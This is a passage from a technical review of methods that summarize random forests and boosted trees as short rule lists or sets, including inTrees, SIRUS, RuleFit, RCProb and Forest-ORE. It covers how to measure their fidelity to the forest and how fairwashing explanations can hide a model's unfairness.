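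One way to allow for the search is to ask how often chance alone would produce a result as good. Hahsler and Hornik based two new measures on this idea. If 50 defaults fell at random among 200 loans, three loans picked beforehand would all be defaults with a probability of 1.5%, and 20 loans would include 16 or more with a probability of about 1 in 15 million. The Bonferroni adjustment, one of the remedies that Jensen and Cohen discuss, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of candidate rules, so with 50,000 candidates the threshold is one in a million. R1 passes and the three-loan leaf does not. Jensen and Cohen also discuss randomization tests, in which the analyst shuffles the outcomes among the records, repeats the whole search and notes the best score. Doing this many times shows how high a rule's score must be before chance is an unlikely explanation. Možina, Demšar and colleagues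 later used randomized data to correct the estimates for individual rules, which made them more accurate.

The most direct remedy is to set some records aside, choose the rules without them, and recompute all three measures on those records. This works for any search, as long as nobody uses the new figures to choose rules again. However, the new figures are less reliable for small rules. If the lender set aside a third of the loans, R1 would cover only about seven of them, and one more or one fewer default would change its precision by 14 percentage points.

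### RuleCOSI+ and RCProb

RuleCOSI+ is a method for rewriting a forest as a short rule list that shows how selection and small samples interact. *RuleCOSI+* (2023), by Obregon and Jung, reports that on 33 data sets it produced rule sets less than half the size of those of RuleFit, an older method, with a similar balance of precision and recall. RuleCOSI+ works through the forest one tree at a time:

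1. It turns each tree into its leaf rules.
2. It joins each rule in the current list with each rule of the next tree. Joining R1 and R3 gives "D over 50 and I at most 30", which covers ten loans, nine of which defaulted.
3. It keeps a joined rule only if its coverage and precision are high enough, then goes through the rules in order, removing the records that each kept rule covers before it measures the rest.
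4. It removes conditions from the surviving rules as long as this lowers a pessimistic estimate of their error.

Finally, it adds a default rule for records that match no other rule. To classify a record, the user reads down the list to the first matching rule and takes its class and probability.

The pessimistic estimate in step 4 is the upper end of a Wilson interval for the error rate, and a setting controls how strict it is. At a mid-range value among those Obregon tried, R1's estimated error rises from 20% to 32% and the three-loan leaf's rises from 0% to 31%, so the leaf still ranks slightly ahead.

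RuleCOSI+ gives each rule a probability equal to the rule's precision on the training records. Joining rules makes regions smaller and purer, and the search favours the purest. When Obregon ran RuleCOSI+ on random forests, 72.6% of the rules, excluding default rules, had a probability of exactly 100%. One rule, from a boosted ensemble, predicted that a wart treatment would succeed for patients aged 50 or under who received it within about eight months. It was right for all 33 training patients it covered, but for only six of the seven new ones.

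Obregon's RCProb keeps the steps of RuleCOSI+ but changes the probabilities. During the search, it estimates them with Naive Bayes, which treats a rule's conditions as independent evidence. For R1, it starts from the base rate and adjusts for D over 40, which occurs in 33 of 50 defaults but only 32 of 150 repayments, and for I of at most 30, which occurs in 21 defaults and 29 repayments. This gives a 69% chance of default. The counts behind this estimate are much larger than the 20 loans in R1, so a few lucky records affect it less.

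For the final list, RCProb mixes the Naive Bayes estimate with an m-estimate. The m-estimate adds up to five imaginary records to the rule, whose default rate is that of the leaf from which the rule came:

$$\hat p=\frac{N}{N+50}\,p_{\text{NB}}+\frac{50}{N+50}\cdot\frac{k+\tau q}{N+\tau},\qquad \tau=\min(5,N).$$

N is the number of training records in the region, k the number with the outcome, and q the leaf's own rate. For R1, q and the m-estimate are both 80%, and the mixture is 77%. The mixture depends mainly on the m-estimate for small rules and on Naive Bayes for large ones. The formula is much less cautious about pure leaves than the Laplace correction. If the three-loan leaf went straight into the list, q and the m-estimate would both be 100%, and the final probability would be at least 94%, compared with 80% under the Laplace correction.

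Obregon tested both methods on 18 data sets with two classes and five with more, ranging from 90 to 17,898 records. The forests had 50 to 250 trees with a maximum depth of three to six tests, and the study measured every result on held-out records. The main score was log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the list gave to the class that occurred. Lower scores are better. The table gives the results for random forests.

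| | RuleCOSI+ (mean) | RCProb (mean) | Median change | Statistically detectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 1.90 | 0.44 | −71.9% | yes |
| Brier score | 0.228 | 0.210 | −3.7% | no |
| Number of rules | 35.8 | 20.0 | −38.7% | yes |
| Conditions per rule | 3.4 | 4.4 | +17.3% | yes |
| Macro-F1 | 0.834 | 0.828 | −0.5% | no |

Macro-F1 measures how well the lists predict each class, giving rare classes the same weight as common ones. RCProb produced shorter lists with somewhat longer rules, and the study detected no loss in classification. For boosted ensembles, log-loss fell by a median of 62.5% and the number of rules by 38.5%.

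The fall in log-loss is large partly because the score heavily penalizes wrong predictions made with certainty. The penalty for a wrong prediction at 100% would be infinite, so Obregon capped it at 34.5, compared with 3.0 for a wrong prediction at 95%. Being certain and wrong in just one case out of 18 would be enough to produce RuleCOSI+'s average of 1.9. RCProb never gives exactly 100%. The Brier score, which averages squared errors and has no such extreme penalty, barely changed. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from removing false certainty, which is still useful to anyone who acts on a rule's probability.

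Temperature scaling can also correct false certainty after a rule list is built. It uses a single number, fitted on separate data, to make all the probabilities more or less extreme without changing any predicted class. Obregon compared it with RCProb on six data sets, using 60% of the records to build the lists, 20% for scaling and 20% for testing. Scaling cut the log-loss of RuleCOSI+ on random forests from 1.14 to 0.29, while RCProb scored 0.25 without scaling and 0.22 with it. RuleCOSI+ was slightly more accurate, at 92.7% against 92.0% for RCProb. Six data sets are too few to establish a general ranking, and Obregon presents the comparison as descriptive. RCProb has the practical advantage of not needing the extra 20% of the data, which matters most for small data sets like the lender's.

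Small rules remained overconfident under both methods. Among rules that applied to one to nine held-out records, the probability attached to a rule exceeded its held-out precision by an average of 19 percentage points for RuleCOSI+ and 13 for RCProb. The gaps were smaller for rules that applied to 10 to 99 held-out records, with RCProb's slightly larger than RuleCOSI+'s. Obregon considers the winner's curse a plausible explanation but did not test it separately. The precision of 39% of the RuleCOSI+ rules and 32% of the RCProb rules could not be checked because they applied to no held-out records.

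## Choosing a short rule set to describe the whole forest

Ranking leaf rules by support, precision or lift is not enough to describe a forest well, because a large forest contains many near-copies of its best rules. The ten top-ranked rules may all cover the same few borrowers and leave everyone else without a rule. Methods for choosing a short rule set therefore evaluate the rules together. Depending on the method, a good set is one that makes few mistakes, changes little when the data change slightly, has few overlaps, or contains as few rules as possible.

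### inTrees: from leaf rules to an ordered list

inTrees (short for "interpretable trees") is Deng's R package for summarizing tree ensembles. It has five steps:

1. It takes the conditions of each leaf rule. The user can cap the depth, since the most informative splits tend to be near the root.
2. It recomputes each rule's outcome on all the training records.
3. It shortens each rule by removing conditions that barely affect the rule's error.
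4. It selects rules that add information to one another.
5. It arranges rules in an ordered list, in which the first matching rule decides.

Step 3 relies on the relative increase in error, which Deng calls decay:

$$\text{decay}_i=\frac{E_{-i}-E_0}{\max(E_0,\,s)}$$

Here E₀ is the rule's current error, E₋ᵢ is its error without condition i, and s is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. inTrees removes the condition if the decay is below a threshold such as 0.05. Deng's example is the rule "if X1 = 0, X2 = 1 and X3 = 0, predict true", which has an error of 0.1. inTrees starts with the last condition, X3 = 0. Without it the error would be 0.2, a decay of 1, so inTrees keeps it. Without X2 = 1 the error would be 0.104, a decay of 0.04, so inTrees removes that condition and 0.104 becomes the new E₀. Without X1 = 0 the error would then be 0.3, a decay of 1.88, so inTrees keeps that condition.

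A relative threshold makes it much harder to remove conditions from accurate rules than from poor ones. A rule with an error of 40% can lose a condition as long as its error stays below 42%, while a rule with no errors keeps any condition whose removal would cause even one error. E₀ also changes after each removal, so several small increases in error can add up.

inTrees shortens two of the lender's eight leaf rules. The rule "D over 30 and I over 35, predict repayment" has an error of 17.8%. Dropping "D over 30" extends the rule to 60 borrowers with low debt ratios, only four of whom defaulted, and lowers its error to 11.4%, so inTrees shortens it to "I over 35, predict repayment". Likewise, "D over 40 and I over 30, predict repayment" becomes "I over 30, predict repayment".

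For step 4, inTrees builds a new table with one row per training record and one column per rule, which holds a 1 if the record satisfies the rule's conditions and a 0 otherwise. It then grows a special random forest on this table. Whenever a tree considers a rule that the forest has not used before, the algorithm multiplies the gain from splitting on it by a penalty factor of at most 1. A near-copy of a rule already in use offers little extra gain, so it rarely gets in. The factor can also shrink with the rule's length:

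$$\lambda_i=\lambda_0\left(1-\gamma\,\frac{l_i}{l^*}\right),$$

where l_i is the number of conditions in the rule and l* is the number in the longest rule. With λ₀ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, the longest rules keep 40% of their gain and rules half as long keep 60%.

Deng tried the steps on invented data with a known answer. A coach picks 10 of 20 players, and the team wins if exactly one of players 1 and 2 is in it. From 100 simulated teams, a forest of 100 trees produced 1,835 distinct sets of conditions. One rule predicted a loss when players 1, 2 and 19 were all absent, and it covered 7% of the teams. Pruning dropped player 19, who has no effect, and this raised the coverage to 22% without adding errors. The selection step kept four rules, one for each combination of players 1 and 2. The ordered list was shorter: win if player 2 plays without player 1, win if player 1 plays without player 2, otherwise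 lose. Both ways of losing fall under "otherwise", so a reader has to work them out.

### The lender's list, and why its order matters

The list-building step starts with all the training records. In each round, it adds the rule with the lowest error to the list, removes the records that rule covers, and measures the other rules again on the remaining records. If two rules have the same error, it picks the one that covers more records, and if they are still tied, the one with fewer conditions. Every round also includes a default rule, which predicts the most common class among the remaining records. The list ends when the default rule is picked.

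With only eight rules, the lender can skip the selection step and build the list directly. The result is:

| Rule, in order | Loans it decides | Defaults among them | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| D at most 30: repay | 95 | 6 | 6% |
| I over 35: repay | 45 | 8 | 18% |
| D over 50: default | 20 | 17 | 15% |
| D over 40 and I at most 30: default | 10 | 7 | 30% |
| Otherwise: repay | 30 | 12 | 40% |

The error of the rule "D over 50, predict default" changes a lot between rounds. It starts at 37%, the second-highest of the eight. By the third round, the rule for incomes over 35 has removed ten borrowers with high debt ratios, eight of whom repaid, and the error of "D over 50" has fallen to 15%, below R1's 20%.

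The list predicts the same class as the forest in all 12 cells of the loan table, and it gets the same 32 loans wrong. But the rule "D over 50, predict default" does not always match the forest when read alone. A borrower with a debt ratio of 55 and an income of 60 gets one default vote out of three, so the forest predicts repayment. The list also predicts repayment, because its income rule comes first. If the lender swapped these two rules, ten predictions would change from repayment to default.

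A rule's precision and lift also depend on its place in the list. "D over 50" has a precision of 85% and a lift of 3.4 among the 20 loans it decides in the list, but 63% and 2.53 among all 30 loans with D over 50. inTrees reports the figures from the round in which it chose the rule, so a reader who copies one rule out of the list should measure it again on all the loans it covers.

Haddouchi and Berrado (2024) point out in *Forest-ORE* that a rule further down a list really consists of its own conditions plus the negation of every rule before it. For example, the rule for D over 50 means "D over 50 and I at most 35". The region a later rule decides may not even be a box. The lender's default rule decides borrowers with D between 30 and 40 and I at most 35, and those with D between 40 and 50 and I between 30 and 35, which together form an L. It also covers 12 of the 50 borrowers who defaulted,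 more than any other entry except the one for D over 50, and has no conditions to explain why it predicts repayment.

Deng compared such lists with single trees on 20 public data sets, using 100 random splits of each into training and test records. The lists' error was detectably lower on 13 data sets and higher on five. On tic-tac-toe positions, the error was 9.4% for the trees and 0.2% for the lists, while on the German credit data it was 27.4% for the trees and 28.6% for the lists. Deng did not include the forests in the comparison, so it cannot show how much accuracy the lists lost relative to the forest or how often the two agreed.

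### Weighted sums: RuleFit and node harvest

A forest adds up its rules, so a short description can do the same with fewer of them. RuleFit, which Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu published in 2008, turns each rule into a column of ones and zeros and fits a linear model to the outcomes y:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_i\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_r \beta_r\, r(x_i)\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_r|\beta_r|$$

Here r(x) is 1 if x satisfies rule r and 0 otherwise, and β_r is the rule's weight. The last term, the lasso penalty, grows in proportion to the absolute value of each weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer rules.

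Node harvest, which Nicolai Meinshausen published in 2010, allows no negative weights. For each training record, the weights of the rules it satisfies add up to 1, so the record's prediction is a weighted average of the mean outcomes in those rules' boxes.

The rules in a weighted sum can be read in any order, but a single rule does not determine the prediction. In the lender's forest, for instance, the sum still predicts repayment for a borrower who satisfies only R2.

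The lasso also handles near-duplicate rules badly. If two rules cover almost the same records, it tends to keep one of them, and a small change in the data can switch which one. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024), by Bonasera and Carrizosa, gives an example from food analysis in which RuleFit had to describe a forest in four rules. RuleFit used cut-offs of both 57.95 and 59.20 on the same feature, so two of the rules overlap in a narrow strip that is probably meaningless. Weights can also mislead. Among strongly correlated rules, a rule associated with higher outcomes can get a negative weight because the weights on other rules already include its effect twice. Node harvest prevents this by not allowing negative weights.

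### SIRUS: keeping the rules that recur

SIRUS (Stable and Interpretable RUle Set) is a method built to return nearly the same rules when the data change a little. Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction*, extended it from classification to predicting numbers. It relies on the idea that a rule found by many trees is less likely to be an accident of one bootstrap sample:

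1. It grows a random forest whose splits can fall only at ten-percent steps (deciles) of each feature.
2. It turns every node, not just every leaf, into a rule, which typically gives about 10,000 of them.
3. It keeps the rules that occur in more than a share p₀ of the trees.
4. It drops any rule that is a linear combination of more frequent ones. For example, "D at most 40" adds nothing once "D over 40" is in.
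5. It combines the rest in a weighted sum without negative weights.

Step 1 makes it possible to count repeated rules. In an ordinary forest, one tree may split at a debt ratio of 40.2 and another at 40.7, and the two rules would count as different even though they are nearly identical. The lender's forest has the same problem, because its three trees split D at 30, 40 and 50 and no rule occurs twice. Bénard and colleagues measured only a small loss of accuracy from the restriction in step 1.

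Each SIRUS rule has an "else" part. For daily ozone readings from Los Angeles in 1976, the most frequent rule predicts an ozone level of 7 if the temperature is below 65°F and 19 otherwise. It occurs in 29% of the trees and has a weight of 0.12. A rule that combines high temperature with low visibility occurs in 6% of the trees but has a weight of 0.31. Rules with more conditions vary more from tree to tree, so most rules that pass the cut-off p₀ have one or two conditions.

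Bénard and colleagues measure stability with the Dice-Sorensen index. For two rule lists A and B, it is

$$\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|},$$

so two lists of ten rules that share six score 0.6. They split each of eight data sets into ten parts, built ten lists while leaving out one part each time, and averaged the index over all pairs of lists. The table averages their results over the data sets. Unexplained variance is the share of the variation in outcomes that the model fails to predict on new records.

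| | Size (number of rules) | Stability | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | thousands | – | 35% |
| RuleFit | 33 | 0.29 | 39% |
| Node harvest | 38 | 0.37 | 43% |
| SIRUS | 8 | 0.76 | 45% |
| SIRUS, enlarged | about 50 | – | 42% |
| Single tree (CART) | 14 | – | 47% |

SIRUS produces by far the most stable and the shortest rule sets, but they are less accurate, by an amount that varies between data sets. On a diabetes data set, its 12 rules left 56% of the variance unexplained, compared with 55% for the forest. On a data set about the age of abalone (a sea snail), SIRUS left 66% unexplained, compared with 56% for a single tree and 44% for the forest.

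The stability figures come from a mild test, since any two of the ten training sets share about 89% of their records. Two separate samples from the same population would differ far more. Bénard and colleagues proved that the probability of getting identical lists from two such samples approaches 1 as the sample size grows. This requires, among other conditions, that the number of trees also grows and that each tree is trained on a shrinking share of the data. The theorem gives no sample size at which the lists are likely to match. A stable list can also disagree with the forest, because a method can leave out the same important exception every time.

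### Writing the goals down: optimization

inTrees picks one rule at a time and never reconsiders. The alternative is to state the goals and limits as a mathematical problem, with a yes-or-no variable for each candidate rule, and let a program called a solver search for the best combination. Mixed-integer programming is the usual way to write such problems.

Liu and colleagues use it to control the number of rules and their length together. Their estimator looks for the weighted sum of rules with the smallest squared error, plus a small penalty on large weights, under a budget:

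$$\sum_j a_j z_j\le K$$

Here z_j is 1 if the estimator picks node j and 0 if it doesn't. If every a_j is 1, K is the maximum number of rules. If a_j is the depth of node j, K limits the total number of conditions, so K = 20 allows ten rules with two conditions each or five with four. Alternatively, a_j can be the number of distinct features in the rule. The estimator cannot pick both a node and one below it in the same tree, so it can cut R1 short at "D over 40" or keep it whole, depending on which improves accuracy more.

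The main experiment used 25 data sets with numerical outcomes and boosted trees of depth three, five or seven. Liu and colleagues extracted between 10 and 25 rules and measured R², the share of variance explained, on held-out records. The strongest competitor was FIRE, an earlier method by two of the three authors that selects rules but cannot shorten them. In relative terms, the new estimator's R² was about 8% higher than FIRE's at depth three, 20% higher at depth five and 50% higher at depth seven. The gain grows with depth because an unshortened rule from a deep tree covers few records. With only ten rules, the median loss of R² relative to the full ensemble was around 10%.

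In a case study of 21,023 intensive-care admissions, ten rules explained 31% of the variance in length of stay, compared with 32% for 1,000 boosted trees and 21% for a single tree. The rules form a scorecard in which the predicted stay starts at the average, and each matching rule adds or subtracts days. For example, having more than 21 kinds of diagnosis adds 1.86 days. The same fact can count in several rules, so a ventilated patient with 22 kinds of diagnosis may also have 3.05 days added by a rule for ventilated patients with more than 16.

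The search is now practical. Liu and colleagues' exact algorithm chose 20 rules from 100 small trees in under two seconds, while a leading commercial solver had not finished after three hours. They used a faster approximate version for the accuracy experiment. Both that experiment and the case study used boosted trees, so the size of the gain on random forests is uncertain.

Forest-ORE aims at a set of rules without order, in which the rules that match a record vote. Haddouchi and Berrado first discard weak rules and near-copies, then minimize the total cost of the chosen ones. Each rule costs

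$$1+(1-\text{precision})+(1-\text{support})+0.1\,a+0.05\,b,$$

where a and b are scaled counts of the features and feature values in the rule. R1 costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 2.1 before the length terms, and R2 costs 1 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 2.1, so this formula treats 20 points of precision as worth exactly 20 points of support. Users who disagree can change the weights.

Forest-ORE also limits overlap and error. By default, no record may match more than three rules, at most half of the covered records may match two or more, and the set's error may exceed the forest's by at most one percentage point. In tests on 36 data sets, Forest-ORE used 3.8 rules per class on average and covered 95% of new records. It agreed with the forest on 95% of those records, but on only 55% of the uncovered ones, which get a default class. The ordered lists of inTrees covered 82% of records and agreed with the forest on 92%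 of those.

Bonasera and Carrizosa impose a stricter limit by requiring every training record to satisfy exactly one chosen rule, as in a single tree. Their program selects rules that make few errors and use tests that recur throughout the forest. In the lender's forest, the only sets of leaf rules that meet this limit are the three original trees. Trees 1 and 2 each get 38 loans wrong and score the same on recurrence, so the program rates them equally, although Tree 1 agrees with the forest on 190 of the 200 loans and Tree 2 on only 170.

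A new record can still match several of the chosen rules or none. Bonasera and Carrizosa suggest using the matching rule with the most training records, or the most common class if no rule matches. They note that anyone who still has the forest can use its prediction instead. On 14 two-class data sets with at most four rules, their method, RuleFit and SIRUS were about equally accurate (79–80%). SIRUS's predictions differed from the forest's least often, on 5% of records against 11% for their method. Yet SIRUS's rules had a condition in common with only 6% of the forest's trees, compared with 36% for their method, so similar predictions don't require similar rules.

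Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, let the user set the goals. They use answer set programming, a logic language in which a user writes requirements and a solver finds the combinations that meet them. With one line each, a user can exclude rules with a support below 5% and cap the total number of conditions at 30. A user can also exclude any rule if another candidate is at least as good on both accuracy and support and better on at least one.

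When the goals favoured short, accurate rules with high coverage, the program reduced about 1,000 to 23,000 candidate rules per forest to one or two. Averaged over 14 data sets, these rule sets matched the forest's predictions on 79% of records, while RuleFit, often with hundreds of rules, matched 95%. The match was only 53% on a set of chess endgames, where the rules predicted that White can win in practically every position. The default class would have given the same predictions with no rules. Takemura and Inoue did not include agreement with the forest among the goals, but they suggest adding it.

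### Settings that change the description

Lists tend to be shorter than sets, and they suit readers who follow them from the top. A set is safer if people will quote rules one at a time, for example in letters to applicants, but only if overlapping rules don't contradict each other. If a set contained both "D over 50, default" and "I over 35, repay", a borrower with a debt ratio of 55 and an income of 60 would match two rules with opposite predictions. The lender can avoid this by using two default rules, "D over 50 and I at most 35" and "D over 40 and I at most 30", and predicting repayment for everyone else. Each rule is true of the forest on its own. No leaf has the first rule's box, so a method that only picks leaf rules can't find it. RuleCOSI+ and RCProb can, because they join rules from different trees, here R2 and R3.

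The best way to choose the number of rules is to build sets of several sizes and find the point where extra rules stop helping. In a wind-speed example from Liu and colleagues, accuracy rose steeply up to 16 rules and hardly at all after that. In SIRUS, the number of rules depends on p₀, which is tuned for accuracy and stability together, with a maximum of 25 rules.

A minimum support guards against small leaves that look accurate by chance, but it can also remove every rule for a rare class. If 1% of loans defaulted, a minimum support of 2% would exclude every rule that covered only defaulters. Forest-ORE avoids this by dividing the number of records a rule covers by the size of the class it predicts, which gives R1 a support of 40% (20 loans divided by 50 defaults) instead of 10%. With this measure, a threshold can be too low to exclude very small rules. Forest-ORE's preset value of 2.5%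 would accept a rule predicting default that covered only two of the lender's loans.

Long rules are harder to read, but limiting their length can remove the exceptions that make a forest accurate. In an ordered list, the limit applies only to the conditions written in each rule. The lender's list has at most two conditions per rule, but a reader needs all four earlier rules to know who falls under "otherwise".

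The rules can describe either the forest's predictions or the recorded outcomes, and this choice is the easiest to overlook. By default, all the methods above fit their rules to recorded outcomes and use the forest mainly to supply candidate rules. The lender's list matches the forest so well partly because this forest predicts the more common outcome in every cell. If the forest wrongly predicted default for the ten borrowers with D between 40 and 50 and I between 30 and 35, four of whom defaulted, inTrees would still return the same list from the same candidate rules. The list would then not show the forest's mistake.

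To describe the forest itself, the lender can replace the outcome column with the forest's predictions and run inTrees again. An error now means a disagreement with the forest. The new list is: D at most 40, repay; I over 35, repay; D over 50, default; I over 30, repay; otherwise default. It also agrees with the forest everywhere, and every rule has zero error. But the first rule covers 135 loans, 17 of which ended in default, so a rule with zero error can still be wrong about which borrowers repay.

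## Checking a short rule set against the forest

The lender can compare a rule list with its forest exactly, because its loan table has only 12 cells. A forest of 500 trees has far too many cells for that. Analysts instead run the short rule set and the forest on the same sample of records and count how often the two agree. This share is the rule set's fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[e(x_i)=f(x_i)]$$

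Here e(x) is the rule set's prediction for record x and f(x) is the forest's. If the forest predicts a number, analysts measure the typical difference between the two predictions instead.

### Fidelity, accuracy and features

Accuracy compares predictions with what happened to the borrowers, so a rule set can score well on one measure and badly on the other. The table shows several one-rule descriptions of the lender's forest. Each predicts repayment for every loan its rule does not cover.

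| Description | Agrees with the forest | Agrees with the outcome | Forest's default predictions reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, repayment for everyone | 85% | 75% | 0 of 30 |
| R1 | 95% | 81% | 20 of 30 |
| R2 | 85% | 81% | 30 of 30 |
| R3 | 90% | 79% | 20 of 30 |
| The forest itself | 100% | 84% | 30 of 30 |

R1 and R2 are equally accurate, but R1 describes the forest much better. A rule set with high fidelity must be about as accurate as the forest, because their accuracies can differ by at most the share of records on which they disagree. But a rule set can be about as accurate as the forest and still disagree with it on many records.

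The first row shows why a fidelity figure needs a baseline. The forest predicts repayment for 170 of the 200 loans, so a description with no rules scores 85%, the same as R2. If a forest predicted default for only 1% of applicants, a description with no rules would score 99%. It helps to report separately, for each class, how many of the forest's predictions the rule set reproduces, as in the last column.

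A rule set can also agree with the forest while relying on other features. Suppose the lender had recorded who rents their home, and the renters among the 65 borrowers with a debt ratio over 40 were exactly the 20 with incomes of at most 30. The rule "D over 40 and rents, predict default" would give the same predictions as R1 on all 200 loans, but no tree in the forest splits on renting. For a new applicant who owns a home and has a debt ratio of 45 and an income of 25, the forest predicts default and the rule does not.

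Structural similarity captures this difference. Mairhöfer and colleagues compare the explanation with each tree in the forest, calculate the share of all features that only one of the two uses, and average that share over the trees. The lender records three features, and R1 differs from the lender's trees by 0.11 on average, while the renting rule differs by 0.56. The measure ignores thresholds, so R1 and R2 score the same. In one simulation with only two features, ten methods had a distance of exactly zero because they all used both features.

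### Fidelity rule by rule

An overall figure does not show which rule is at fault. To find out, the lender can count how often the forest predicts default inside each rule region.

| Rule | Loans | Forest predicts default | Loans that defaulted | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 3.2 |
| R2 | 60 | 30 | 36 | 2.4 |
| R3 | 30 | 20 | 19 | 2.53 |

R1 matches the forest on every loan it covers, while R2 matches it on only half. R3's region mixes two very different groups, although its lift of 2.53 makes it look sound. Twenty of its loans went to borrowers with incomes of at most 35. The forest predicts default for all 20, and 17 of them defaulted. The other ten went to borrowers with incomes over 35. The forest predicts repayment for all ten, and only two defaulted, which is below the base rate. If the lender published R3, a borrower with a debt ratio of 55 and an income of 60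 would wrongly expect a refusal.

### Comparing 12 methods

Until recently there was little evidence on which methods produce faithful descriptions. One earlier study compared two rule methods on six data sets, and another compared four kinds of tree in three simulations. Mairhöfer and colleagues compared 12 methods:

- six simple models trained on the forest's predictions: a linear regression, an ordinary CART tree (OC-CART), two kinds of tree that pick their splits with statistical tests (CTree and MOB), and two kinds whose leaves hold small linear equations (GUIDE and SLIM);
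- two trees meant to represent the forest: MRT, which is the forest's own tree that differs least from the others, and ART, a new tree built to resemble them;
- the rule methods inTrees, SIRUS, node harvest and RuleFit.

A single decision tree trained on the recorded outcomes served as a reference. The study used 11 simulations, each repeated 100 times, and 67 public data sets, 39 for classification and 28 for regression. It measured agreement with the forest's predictions, similarity in the features used, the number of splits or conditions, accuracy in predicting the true outcomes, and computing time. In the simulations, it also checked whether each method used features that affected the outcome or noise features.

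No method won on everything. On the public data sets, the best average ranks were as follows:

| Aim | Predicting a class | Predicting a number |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with the forest's predictions | inTrees, then CTree and OC-CART | SLIM |
| Use the same features as the forest | MRT, then inTrees | MRT, then SIRUS |
| Use few splits or conditions | ART and CTree | ART |
| Predict the true outcome | inTrees | SLIM |

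inTrees agreed best with the forest's classes even though it takes each rule's outcome from the records, while CTree and OC-CART learned directly from the forest's predictions. Its competition was limited, though, because six of the 12 methods could only predict numbers in the software used. On numbers, inTrees and RuleFit were the worst at predicting the true outcomes. In some simulations they did worse than simply predicting the average.

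One simulation used Deng's example of a team that wins if exactly one of two players is in it. RuleFit agreed most closely with the forest but selected quite different features, while inTrees was best at predicting which teams won. If the forest had been right about every team, the method that agreed with it most closely would almost certainly have predicted the winners best too, so RuleFit was probably reproducing some of the forest's mistakes. An explanation of the forest should reproduce its mistakes, but this makes RuleFit a poor guide to why teams win.

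MRT had the opposite problem in a simulation with 100 features, only eight of which had any effect. The tree it picked from the forest used all 92 noise features and had 671 splits, while node harvest found seven of the eight real features and used no noise features. Trees in a forest split on noise partly because the algorithm considers only a few random features at each split, so MRT may give an accurate picture of the forest. But a reader who assumed its features were causes of the outcome would usually be wrong.

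Node harvest gave results for only 13 of the 28 numerical data sets, mostly because of numerical errors. ART and RuleFit each exceeded the 24-hour limit on two very large data sets, and RuleFit could not handle classes with one record or none. CRAN, the main archive of R packages, has removed inTrees, SIRUS and node harvest because their maintainers did not fix problems, but old versions are still available.

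### Limits of the comparison

The forests may have been easier to summarize than those in ordinary use because the study set a minimum node size of 10% of the training records. If that limit applied to leaves, no tree could have more than ten, so there would be much less for a short rule set to leave out than in a forest with 100 leaves per tree. However, one picked tree had 671 splits, which doesn't fit this limit, and the article describes such trees as unconstrained. It is therefore unclear how shallow the forests were.

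SIRUS, RuleFit and node harvest each grew new trees on the predictions of the forest under study and took their rules from those trees. Their results therefore show how well they imitate a forest, not how well they find the rules inside it.

The set-up may also partly explain the poor result of inTrees on numbers. For these data sets, the study replaced the usual selection step with a ranking by error and kept rules from the top until they reached a limit of about nine conditions in total. Such a ranking easily fills up with near-copies of one good rule.

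The study did not tune any method to the data, and it reports ranks, which show the order of the methods but not the size of the differences between them. Its length measure counts the splits in a SLIM tree but not the equations in the leaves, so SLIM is harder to read than its score suggests. The results also reveal little about rare outcomes, because the study merged classes that made up less than 20% of the records. For a lender whose defaults are rare, the comparison is a reason to try inTrees first and then measure its fidelity on the lender's own data.

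### Rule sets that make a biased forest look fair

A rule set with high fidelity can still mislead people about how a forest treats different groups. Suppose 100 of the lender's borrowers live in the north of a city and 100 in the south. The forest predicts default for 20 northern and ten southern borrowers. R1 covers ten of these borrowers on each side and misses the other ten, who all live in the north and have debt ratios over 50 and incomes between 30 and 35. A summary consisting of R1 would have 95% fidelity but would seem to treat north and south alike.

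The difference disappears by accident here, but a company could also choose such a summary on purpose. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) gave this practice its name. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a positive prediction. For a random forest that predicted who earns over $50,000 a year, the difference between men and women was 13 percentage points. They found a rule list that agreed with the forest on 91% of the people concerned but showed a difference of only 6 points. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature for the forest but the least important for the rule list.

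The result was weaker for a forest that predicted reoffending. The rule list cut the difference between racial groups from 17 points to 8, but agreed with the forest on only 75% of people. Fidelity that low should be enough to make an auditor suspicious.

A simple explanation can hide a model's unfairness even when its fidelity is checked on new people. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) studied several kinds of model on four data sets, including one on credit card defaults. They found simple explanations that showed less than half of the original model's unfairness, with fidelity above 90% on three of the data sets and above 81% on the fourth. Fidelity was about as high for people whose data was not used to build the explanations. Many explanations also stayed faithful when another model replaced the original. One that agreed with a neural network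 on 95% of people agreed with three other models, including a random forest, on 93–95%.

This is possible because many simple models can imitate a forest equally well but differ in how fair they look. The 2021 study therefore suggests measuring the whole range of unfairness among explanations with similar fidelity. If the range is narrow and close to the forest's own unfairness, none of these explanations can be very misleading about the forest's fairness. The range was wider for the income data than for the reoffending data.

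Another approach is to measure fidelity separately in each group. In the lender's case, R1 reproduces all ten of the forest's default predictions in the south but only ten of the 20 in the north. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) turns this comparison into a test. For each group, the test records how often the explanation gives a positive prediction when the model does and when the model does not. It flags the explanation if the groups differ by more than a set threshold. For a decision tree explaining a random forest that predicted reoffending, halving the apparent unfairness quadrupled the difference between the groups' figures.

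The same study proved that some distortion is normal. Let T be the share of the model's positive predictions that the explanation reproduces, and F the share of its negative predictions that the explanation turns positive. If T and F are the same in both groups and the model's unfairness is Δ, the explanation understates it by

$$\Delta\,(1+F-T).$$

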